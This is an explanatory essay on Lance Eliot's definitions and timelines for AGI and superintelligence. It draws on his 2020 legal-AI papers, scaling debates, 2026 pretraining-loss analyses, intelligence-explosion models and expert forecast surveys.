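# Lance Eliot on how and when AI might reach general intelligence and superintelligence

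## Who Lance Eliot is and what he would count as AGI

Lance Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who writes a column on AI for the business magazine Forbes. Much of his recent writing concerns two kinds of AI that several large companies are trying to build: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human intellectual ability across the board, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would exceed it. In *A Year's Worth Of Analyses And Insights*, a round-up of his 2025 columns on both, Eliot answered the claim that such AI was about to arrive with a "not yet", judging by the column's teaser.

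In 2020 Eliot was chief AI scientist at his company, Techbrium, and a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. He had earlier taught at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI laboratory, and had worked as a technology executive and venture capitalist, according to an author note in the National Law Review. His Forbes column had more than 8.1 million views, according to the same note, which is promotional in tone.

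This account of what Eliot means by AGI is based on three papers he wrote in 2020 about AI and law. His Forbes columns, which discuss how and when AGI might arrive, are represented here only by titles, short listings and machine-generated summaries, so anything said about them is second-hand. His views may also have changed since 2020.

### Three meanings of the singularity

"Singularity" is an older and looser word than AGI. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote of technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Later writers used the word for the moment when AI reaches human intelligence, passes it, or begins to improve itself rapidly. Rapid self-improvement is also called the intelligence explosion, a term that goes back to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine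 that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In mathematics, growth leads to a singularity only if it reaches infinity in a finite time, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that people now use the word for any rapid take-off.

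In *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, Eliot (2020) tried to sort out what people mean by "singularity" before applying the term to law. He separated three events: (a) AI attains human intelligence, (b) AI surpasses it, and (c) an intelligence explosion occurs. Some people use the term for one of these events, while others require two or all three. That makes seven possible definitions, and Eliot left room for others.

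The choice depends partly on what people think is possible. Those who believe that nothing can exceed human intellect can only choose (a). Others think an AI well below human level might set off an intelligence explosion and move past (a) to (b) almost at once. Still others expect superintelligence to come from a more ordinary process without an explosion, or from a very slow explosion.

Eliot counts human-level AI as enough for the singularity. He reasons that the singularity is already a highly speculative idea, and that human-level AI could by itself do society as much good or harm as people expect from superintelligence. His main reason is that the owners of a human-level AI could copy it and spread it around the world, which nobody can do with a human mind. For readers who want the definition to include superintelligence, he offers a compromise with two phases, the first beginning with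 human-level AI and the second with superintelligence.

He has less patience with people who refuse the compromise and count only superintelligence as AGI. He objects that nobody has given substantive criteria for superintelligence, so observers could mistake a human-level AI for a superintelligent one and have no way to tell the difference. He dismisses the reply that people will know superintelligence when they see it.

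This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Genewein and colleagues describe an ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that interest people. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to old technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and let it do the task. This definition gives the word a meaning but is hard to use as a test, since nobody will assemble the experts and wait a decade. An evaluator would have to estimate what they might have achieved, so the mistaken identity that worries Eliot is still possible.

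The DeepMind definition also poses a problem for his argument from copying. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If a million copies of a human-level AI could together outperform a whole research field, they would be an ASI on this definition. Copying, which is Eliot's reason for leaving superintelligence out, would then be one way to reach it. It is uncertain whether copies would combine this well, since they might all share the same blind spots.

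### Levels 5 and 6

Eliot was similarly cautious when he drew up a scale for AI that does legal reasoning. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) adapts the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Levels 0 to 2 run from paper files to software that helps a lawyer, and Level 3 is semi-autonomous. At Level 4, an AI reasons without human help inside a limited area such as real estate law. At Level 5, it does so across all of law, with the ability of a human versed in the subject. Level 6 is superhuman. Eliot listed the status of Levels 4 and 5 as "None As Yet" and of Level 6 as "Indeterminate".

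He saw no clear path to Level 5 and acknowledged that systems might never reach it. He included Level 6 as a placeholder, for completeness. He said nobody yet knows what superhuman legal thinking would consist of, and he declined to predict whether any system would ever reach that level.

Eliot mentions the possibility that legal reasoning depends so heavily on general intelligence that nobody can separate the two. In that case, a Level 5 system would be close to an AGI. Otherwise, it could be very good at legal work but useless at most other things.

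Eliot had no metric for the boundaries between levels, so he fell back on a "reasonableness test" and suggested that a standards body might one day certify systems. He ruled out fractional levels, so a vendor cannot advertise a system as Level 2.5. He also recognized that someone might game Level 4 by dividing the law into ever smaller subdomains until autonomy within one becomes trivial.

Eliot used the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge whether AGI had arrived. An inquirer questions a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the inquirer cannot tell which is which. In *Turing Test and the Practice of Law*, Eliot (2020) held that no AI had yet passed an unrestricted version, because existing contests limited the time or the topics. He would not accept five minutes of questions as enough, and probably not a single round either, since an inquirer who guessed at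 random would let the machine pass half the time.

He then adapted the test to his levels. An expert in the relevant area of law would question a Level 4 system. For Level 5 he wanted several experts, covering every area of law, because any area they skipped would leave the result in doubt. For Level 6 he wanted the world's best experts to ask legal questions that human reasoning has failed to resolve. He admitted that this last test would be awkward, because people would be writing it for a system more intelligent than themselves.

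Turing's format also would not separate Level 6 from Level 5. A machine that produces a fifty-digit answer to a sum shows that it isn't human, and Eliot notes that designers might therefore have it feign human mistakes. A superhuman system would then either fail for being too good or pass by looking human.

His other suggestion, a question that no one has been able to answer, works better, and examples have since appeared in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Human specialists had worked on both problems without settling them. Such results are good evidence of superhuman ability on particular problems, but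 Level 6 covers an entire field.

### Why observers might disagree about arrival

The later part of the singularity paper deals with a narrower idea, the "legal singularity". The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie coined this for the point at which more data and better inference make legal uncertainty obsolete. Eliot complains that writers on the subject talk past one another because they leave their assumptions unstated, and he lays out twelve dimensions on which they differ. Some concern consequences, such as the fate of the legal profession. Four bear on how anyone would recognise arrival:

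- pace, from gradual to instantaneous;
- capability, from human-level to superhuman;
- scope, from some areas of law to all of it;
- certainty, from partial to absolute.

Eliot plots two imaginary researchers on these scales, one who expects a mostly gradual arrival through human-level AI, one area of law at a time, and another whose views fall near the extremes. He also divides the legal singularity into Stage A at Level 4, Stage B at Level 5 and Stage C at Level 6. Two people who agree on every fact about the AI could still date the singularity years apart, because one accepts partial scope and announces it at Stage A while the other wants all of law covered and waits for Stage B.

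He objects most strongly to using absolute certainty as the criterion. Any remaining doubt about a point of law would mean that the legal singularity had not arrived, and a new doubt later would undo it. Definitions of AGI that require a perfect score have much the same problem.

### A theorem prover that forgets

A system might prove major theorems but fail at some ordinary tasks, such as remembering what a colleague told it last week and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

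Some older standards for AGI include physical tasks, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts two examples. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon grease a car and play office politics. The "coffee test", which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's home. The theorem prover fails both standards. Kitchen skills don't matter on Eliot's standard, because Turing's test deliberately leaves the body out, but memory does. An inquirer with enough time could come back a week later and ask about the first conversation. The system would therefore fail as an AGI, although by analogy with the legal scale it might rank as a Level 4 in mathematics.

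It also fails under *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, who require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth 10 percent, and only 100 percent counts as AGI. Mathematics can contribute at most ten points, no matter how hard the theorems a system proves. A system with no long-term memory storage and full marks elsewhere would score 90, which looks close to success. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this averaging because excellence in one ability can hide a complete absence in another. With a geometric mean, the same system would score zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the educated-adult standard to systems that researchers evaluated in 2024 and 2025, and finds that they fail it, with memory storage a prominent deficit.

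*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties. By this measure, the theorem prover is among the systems that fall below the human median on at least one faculty. Most people would not meet the higher profile, which requires scoring above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, about one person in a thousand would meet it (one half to the tenth power is 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger.

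The system is most likely to count as AGI under the definition from Genewein and colleagues, which requires median human performance on *most* cognitive tasks. It could qualify despite a bad memory if it did well enough on other tasks. They expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many things, and they judge current models "not yet general enough". The system would clearly fail their definition of ASI, which covers virtually all tasks.

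Because these standards differ so much, contradictory announcements are unsurprising. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive made that claim while no one could agree on what it meant. Eliot took up a related question in a Forbes column of May 2025, which, judging by its title and listing, contrasts convergence of evidence with expert consensus. Neither method would easily settle the case of the theorem prover, because experts with different definitions would not reach a consensus, and separate tests can converge only if they measure the same thing.

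Genewein and colleagues think an exact threshold matters less than this dispute suggests. They use the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. This measure treats intelligence as a continuum, and they need only a large gap between AGI and ASI, not a precise line for either. They also doubt that the arrival of AGI would change society in one large step. A series of changes seems more likely to them, and some would come even if the best models stopped improving. For example, if the computing cost of a fixed task fell fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

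Eliot is closer to this view than his demand for criteria suggests, since he accepts human-level AI as the singularity because of its effects. But some decisions need a clear threshold. A legal authority that lets AI practise law without a human lawyer has to decide which systems qualify, and a vendor that sells a product as Level 4 may face a lawsuit if it turns out to be Level 3. Forecasts also need a threshold, including the 2040 date for AGI that Eliot uses in his columns.

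## Scaling up present methods or waiting for a breakthrough

A forecast date such as 2040 depends on how AI progresses until then. According to machine-generated summaries, Eliot's columns describe seven paths from today's AI to AGI: linear, S-curve, hockey stick, rambling, moonshot, never-ending and dead-end. The paths differ partly in whether AI would reach AGI through scaling or a breakthrough. Scaling means using more computing power, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods. A breakthrough is a new method that enlarging present systems would not produce by itself.

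### The seven paths

Most of the names describe the shape of a graph of AI capability over time. The signs an observer would see are inferences from those shapes, not tests Eliot proposed.

- On the linear path, capability rises by about the same amount each year, driven by larger models and steady engineering. Each new model would beat the last by a similar margin.
- On the S-curve path, progress speeds up, flattens and later resumes. AI research has stalled before, in the "AI winters" that began in the 1970s and 1980s. An observer would see larger models bring smaller gains, perhaps for years, until researchers got past the obstacle.
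- On the hockey stick path, progress is slow for a long time and then turns sharply upward. The cause might be a new method, or an ability that appears only in models above a certain size. An observer could not be sure of the bend until some time after it.
- The rambling path has no regular shape. Hype, disappointment and outside events such as wars or new laws push progress back and forth, and forecasts swing with them.
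- The moonshot path is a sudden leap, for which the main candidate is an intelligence explosion. Progress might look ordinary until a year or two before AGI.
- On the never-ending path, researchers keep trying and never arrive. An observer would see new records every year and the same gaps in ability.
- On the dead-end path, the research runs out of ideas that work. Spending would rise while results stayed flat, and then investors would leave.

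Only the linear path clearly needs no breakthrough. The S-curve usually needs one to end its plateau, but if a shortage of chips or data caused the plateau, more supply would end it. The hockey stick and rambling paths could happen with or without a breakthrough. The moonshot needs AI that can improve AI, which scaling might or might not produce. On the last two paths, AGI is either impossible or requires a breakthrough that never comes.

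According to one summary, the S-curve is the most probable path. That ranking may not be Eliot's own opinion, since one summary credits the list of paths to him and another credits it to AI researchers. The paths are also hard to tell apart while progress is under way, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and the never-ending path can look like the linear one for decades.

### The case for each side

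In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a case that favours scale. He thinks most of the modern AI techniques aimed at particular abilities only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, developers should expect more intelligence from better predictors, and more computing power is one dependable way to get them.

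Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these make "effective compute" grow about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase. The effect on capability is less certain. Capability would grow linearly if each equal step required ten times as much compute as the last, but exponentially if it rose in proportion to compute.

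Although the algorithmic part of this estimate isn't strictly scaling, Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many small changes, and much less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

Many researchers have doubted that scaling up present methods is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, included a survey in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, thought the vast investment in scaling was misplaced without a comparable effort to understand the systems.

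According to The Decoder, a news site, the doubters thought current systems lacked long-term planning, continuous learning and a basic understanding of the real world. It also reported that 60 percent of respondents expected human-like thinking to require methods that were at least half symbolic, meaning methods that work with explicit rules and logic.

The survey is a weaker guide now than it was in 2025. A panel of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were only just appearing then. About 67 percent of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The developers of the largest models were therefore probably a small minority. These developers would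 have known more about unreleased systems, but they also had more money at stake. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous, since one respondent might have counted reasoning models as a current approach and another as a new one.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that AI companies pay for elaborate practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, while people don't have to rehearse every program they will ever use. His argument about continuous learning was that either AI will soon learn on the job by itself, which would make this rehearsal pointless, or it won't, in which case AGI is not imminent.

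One way out of this dilemma is for a model to practise AI research, since a model that became good enough at it might discover how to learn on the job. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models need only further training to become superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build still smarter AI. In 2020 Eliot noted a common complaint in the field that timelines for the singularity rely on breakthroughs nobody has made. If Larsen and his co-authors are right, scaling could produce AI researchers that make those breakthroughs.

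### Did scaling speed up in 2026?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a text is the average over all its tokens.

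In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. The probability that a model typically gives to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

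Under standard scaling laws, the fall in loss should have slowed, because each doubling of compute removes a roughly constant fraction of the loss that training can still remove. To estimate how much extra compute could explain the change, suppose instead that every doubling cuts the loss by the same amount, an assumption that favors compute as the explanation. For the loss to fall seven times faster, the factor by which compute grows each year must be raised to the seventh power. A company whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year, the long-run rate for the largest training runs, would have to increase it about 16,000-fold in a year, which is impossible. But if its compute had been growing by only 50% a year, a 17-fold increase would be enough.

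The lower starting point may be closer to the truth. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is correct, part of the acceleration is delayed progress, and the company can't repeat that catch-up every year. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would do much to separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

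Better methods need not be breakthroughs, however. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one public model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Data can be improved by filtering web pages better, which is hardly a breakthrough but is also not the same as using more data.

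Their experiment may underrate model design, because some inventions work well only in large systems. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with made-up numbers, of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in one training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. The larger gain requires both the invention and the scale, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

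Loss also leaves out post-training, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

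So which path the evidence supports depends on the measure used. Judged by loss, OpenAI was on a plateau until early 2026 and then began improving again, much as the S-curve path predicts. The plateau fits the mood of the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines declaring scaling dead, followed by the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5. But capability did not flatten, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of its four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. According to Techkoll, two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and that doing this better can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes.

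The loss graph itself may also be unreliable. The sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artifact of measurement, though he doubts it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

The 2026 figures are good evidence that pretraining still produces gains. They are much weaker evidence that scaling alone leads to AGI, because OpenAI improved its methods while it scaled, and the reasoning models that drove progress during the plateau depended on reinforcement learning. The best-supported account of recent progress is a series of modest inventions, each applied at very large scale. Eliot's seven paths allow for this combination, which a strict choice between scaling and breakthroughs would exclude.

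### An explosion in 2038

In one summary's timeline for the moonshot path, AI improves steadily until 2038 without becoming AGI. An intelligence explosion follows in 2038 and 2039, and by 2040 people generally agree that AGI has arrived. However, according to the same summary, there is no evidence that such a chain reaction can happen, and nobody knows what would trigger it, how long it would last or where it would stop.

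Eliot had similar doubts in 2020, when he wrote that nobody knew the minimum intelligence needed to start an intelligence explosion or how far it could go. He compared the explosion to the fire that some scientists feared an atomic bomb might spread around the globe. Physicists could calculate that such a reaction would die out. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AI research, but we can use a simple model (not one of Eliot's) to identify the number that matters.

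Suppose that one unit of improvement in AI makes it possible to achieve *k* further units, each of which leads to *k* more. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The unknown trigger is whatever raises *k* to 1, and the stopping point depends on when *k* falls below 1 again. The duration depends on how long each round takes, which the formula leaves out. If a round takes a year and *k* is 1.1, each year's gain is only a tenth larger than the last, so few people would call the growth an explosion.

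In practice *k* would probably change as researchers used up the easy improvements. If it started at 1.2 and fell by 0.1 each round, the gains would grow at first, then shrink, and total about 8.4 units. A constant *k* of 0.9 would produce more, 10 units, even though that chain reaction never becomes self-sustaining.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, discusses recent evidence relevant to the size of *k*, drawn from what METR learned about AI-assisted research at Anthropic. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In the simple model, *k* is roughly the product of the strengths of these links. With invented strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.2, *k* is 0.9 and the reaction dies out. Raising the middle strength to 0.6 makes *k* 1.08, and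 the reaction continues.

Much of the disagreement is about that middle link. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a huge increase in labour might achieve little without more compute. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while its training compute grew no faster than before, and METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. It doesn't rule out the more moderate view that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before, but writes that it "could still go either way".

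The doubt about evidence needs updating, because there is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research, though not that the process can sustain itself. If feedback was already strong in 2026, the moonshot timetable of twelve more years of steady progress followed by a sudden explosion would need a special explanation, such as a bottleneck that lasts until 2038 and then disappears. A gradual acceleration with years of warning seems more natural. Even if *k* stays below 1, Davidson expects progress to become much faster once AI automates the research.

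People might also prevent an intelligence explosion. Eliot quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that could stop intelligent systems from creating others. Pachocki now offers a practical proposal for active prevention, in which developers would agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen and his co-authors support the idea but warn that unused discoveries would accumulate while developers observed such a limit. A company that broke it could then catch up very quickly, and its progress would follow a hockey-stick curve.

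### From AGI to ASI

The step from AGI to superintelligence raises the same issues. In 2020, Eliot did not choose between an intelligence explosion, a route to superintelligence without one, and no superintelligence. He mentioned a slow explosion, in which intelligence seeps out and combines with other intelligence instead of erupting.

Genewein and colleagues discuss four pathways:

- scaling up an AGI;
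- a paradigm shift, meaning a fundamentally new approach to AI;
- a large collective of AI agents whose combined ability is superintelligent;
- recursive improvement, in which AI improves AI.

Of the four pathways, only recursive improvement corresponds to Eliot's explosion, and even that need not be explosive. It can include a model preparing better training data for its successor, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly already happening. They expect obstacles to slow any runaway growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. The other three pathways add detail to Eliot's second position, which he had barely developed. They could lead to superintelligence even if *k* never reached 1.

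A collective of AIs is the closest to Eliot's picture of intelligence combining with other intelligence, and it depends heavily on scale. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would be 10 billion times larger. For every copy of an AI that developers can run today, they could then in principle run more copies than there are people. The possibility of such a collective also weakens the claim that superintelligence is impossible, because billions of human-level minds together might exceed the human intellect even if no single mind can.

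Genewein and colleagues don't assume that any of this will happen, and they accept that present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade, perhaps before AGI. A shortage of good training data is one possible obstacle, although AI might get around it by learning from its own experience in simulations and the real world. The time between AGI and ASI would also vary greatly by pathway. Recursive improvement could lead from one to the other within months if each round were short and *k* stayed above 1, while the timing of a paradigm shift would depend on when a person or an AI discovered it.

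## When AGI might arrive: lab leaders, surveys and Eliot's 2040 date

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI within a few years, while the best-known surveys of researchers have produced dates in the late 2040s or later. Eliot's date of 2040 falls between the two. According to machine-generated summaries of his columns, he considers 2040 the consensus among AI experts and prefers it to 2030, which he associates with prominent people in the field.

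### What the lab leaders have predicted

Lab leaders became more confident around the start of 2025, just after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. In January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, without giving a date, that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful AI in two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the previous autumn that AGI was perhaps ten years away, but now thought it was probably three to five.

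*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". Much of that change reflects the time that had passed. Three to five years from January 2025 means 2028 to 2030, and two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, so the expected date has hardly moved. It is sooner than the date implied by an estimate from earlier in 2026, which was also three to five years, but outlets disagree about what he said when.

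Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which almost no human would pass, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity by itself. In a conversation at Stanford in June, which McDowell (2026) published, he said people would look back in ten years and realise they had been in "the foothills of the singularity", but that prediction is too vague to check against a date.

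Amodei's forecast is easier to check because its deadline falls between January 2027 and January 2028. Kanchwala recalls him predicting at Davos in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years.

### A date chosen in advance

According to the summaries, Eliot built his roadmap by assuming that AGI arrives in 2040 and filling in the earlier years with plausible developments, such as the intelligence explosion of 2038 in the moonshot version. The roadmap is therefore not independent evidence for 2040. If he had started from 2050, he would have moved the explosion to 2048 and had to change little else. A proper forecast would base the date on measurements, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete.

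In 2020 Eliot was wary of dates altogether. He wrote that we do not know whether the singularity will happen. He contrasted the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who holds that it is near, with the more sceptical view that it might never be. He observed that timelines rely on undiscovered breakthroughs and also assume that progress will continue along some expected path. He added that scientists have often been wildly wrong about the future of their own subjects, which is a reason to doubt dates that rest on the authority of experts.

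Eliot also borrowed Chalmers's word "defeaters" for the disasters, disinclination or active prevention that could disrupt a timeline. A nuclear war might set technology back a long way, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. Chalmers added that we cannot rule out such events by considering AI alone. They could make a forecast wrong by decades even if its assumptions about the technology were right.

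The "not yet" in the listing for Eliot's review of 2025 would suit 2030 as well as 2040.

### Do experts agree on 2040?

A "consensus" date for AGI might be one that most experts accept, or only one near the middle of their answers. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports on a fall 2023 survey of 231 experts and analysts about AGI by 2040, including whether there would be a scientific consensus by then that someone had achieved it. They split almost evenly. 2040 was a reasonable midpoint for that group, but it wasn't a consensus in the stronger sense because half of them rejected it.

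The 2040 figure also appears in the press. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* covers an analysis in which Cem Dilmegani of the firm AIMultiple examined about 8,600 predictions and concluded that scientists generally expect AGI before 2040. Scientists and entrepreneurs made the predictions between 2009 and 2023, so some came more than a decade before ChatGPT and others after its release.

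A better source is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. The milestone closest to AGI was "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The equivalent survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, had put the 50 percent point at 2060, and the 2016 survey had put it at 2061.

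The 2047 figure is the year in which the respondents' average probability of AGI reached 50 percent, not a date on which they agreed. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. If 60 percent of respondents had been sure of 2047 and the rest had been sure that AGI would take another century, the method would still have given 2047. The real answers also varied widely. The larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise than in 2022, but individual views had not converged.

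The format of the question made a large difference to the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years each would take to reach, while the other half got fixed years and were asked for probabilities. The 50 percent point was 17 years after 2023 (2040) for the first group and 34 years after (2057) for the second. The first result matches Eliot's date, probably by coincidence, but the two ways of asking are equally reasonable.

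Asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the answer much further. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their 50 percent point was 2116. The two dates are about 70 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. One possible reason is that the respondents asked about occupations first had to think about surgeons, truck drivers and a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they may have had the hardest cases in mind.

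About 15 percent of the researchers who received the 2023 survey replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. People excited about AI might have been more likely to reply, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes "sooner than we thought", reports a newer round from 2024, so 2047 is no longer the latest estimate.

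### What the 2026 panel was asked

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

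Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen if it did. For the purposes of the question, an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by the standards of 2025) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
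- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

These years assume the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived. Allowing for the chance that it won't makes the dates later. A 25 percent chance by 2039, multiplied by the 80 percent chance of agreement this century, gives an overall chance of 20 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These overall figures are rough, because medians from two questions don't combine exactly. Still, on this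 definition, 2040 is well before the experts' central date.

The missing 20 percent includes Chalmers's defeaters and the possibility that AGI is too hard. AI Impacts instead told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Eliot's hedges therefore apply fully to both surveys. Quoting 2047 or 2050 without the conditions assumes that there will be no war and no ban.

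The LEAP date is later than the one from 2023, which is odd because LEAP leaves out physical work and its panelists had seen more than two extra years of progress. The wording may explain some of the difference. AI Impacts asked when machines *could* do the tasks, and told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. LEAP requires a product on the market at a limited price, and then a majority vote. A panelist who expects such a product in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to agree that it qualifies should answer 2045.

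Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misreport. The institute revised its first report on the panel after an error involving such a question, according to comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A footnote to the 2026 results defines the milestone a second way, as the first year in which a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panelist using that definition could reasonably name a later year.

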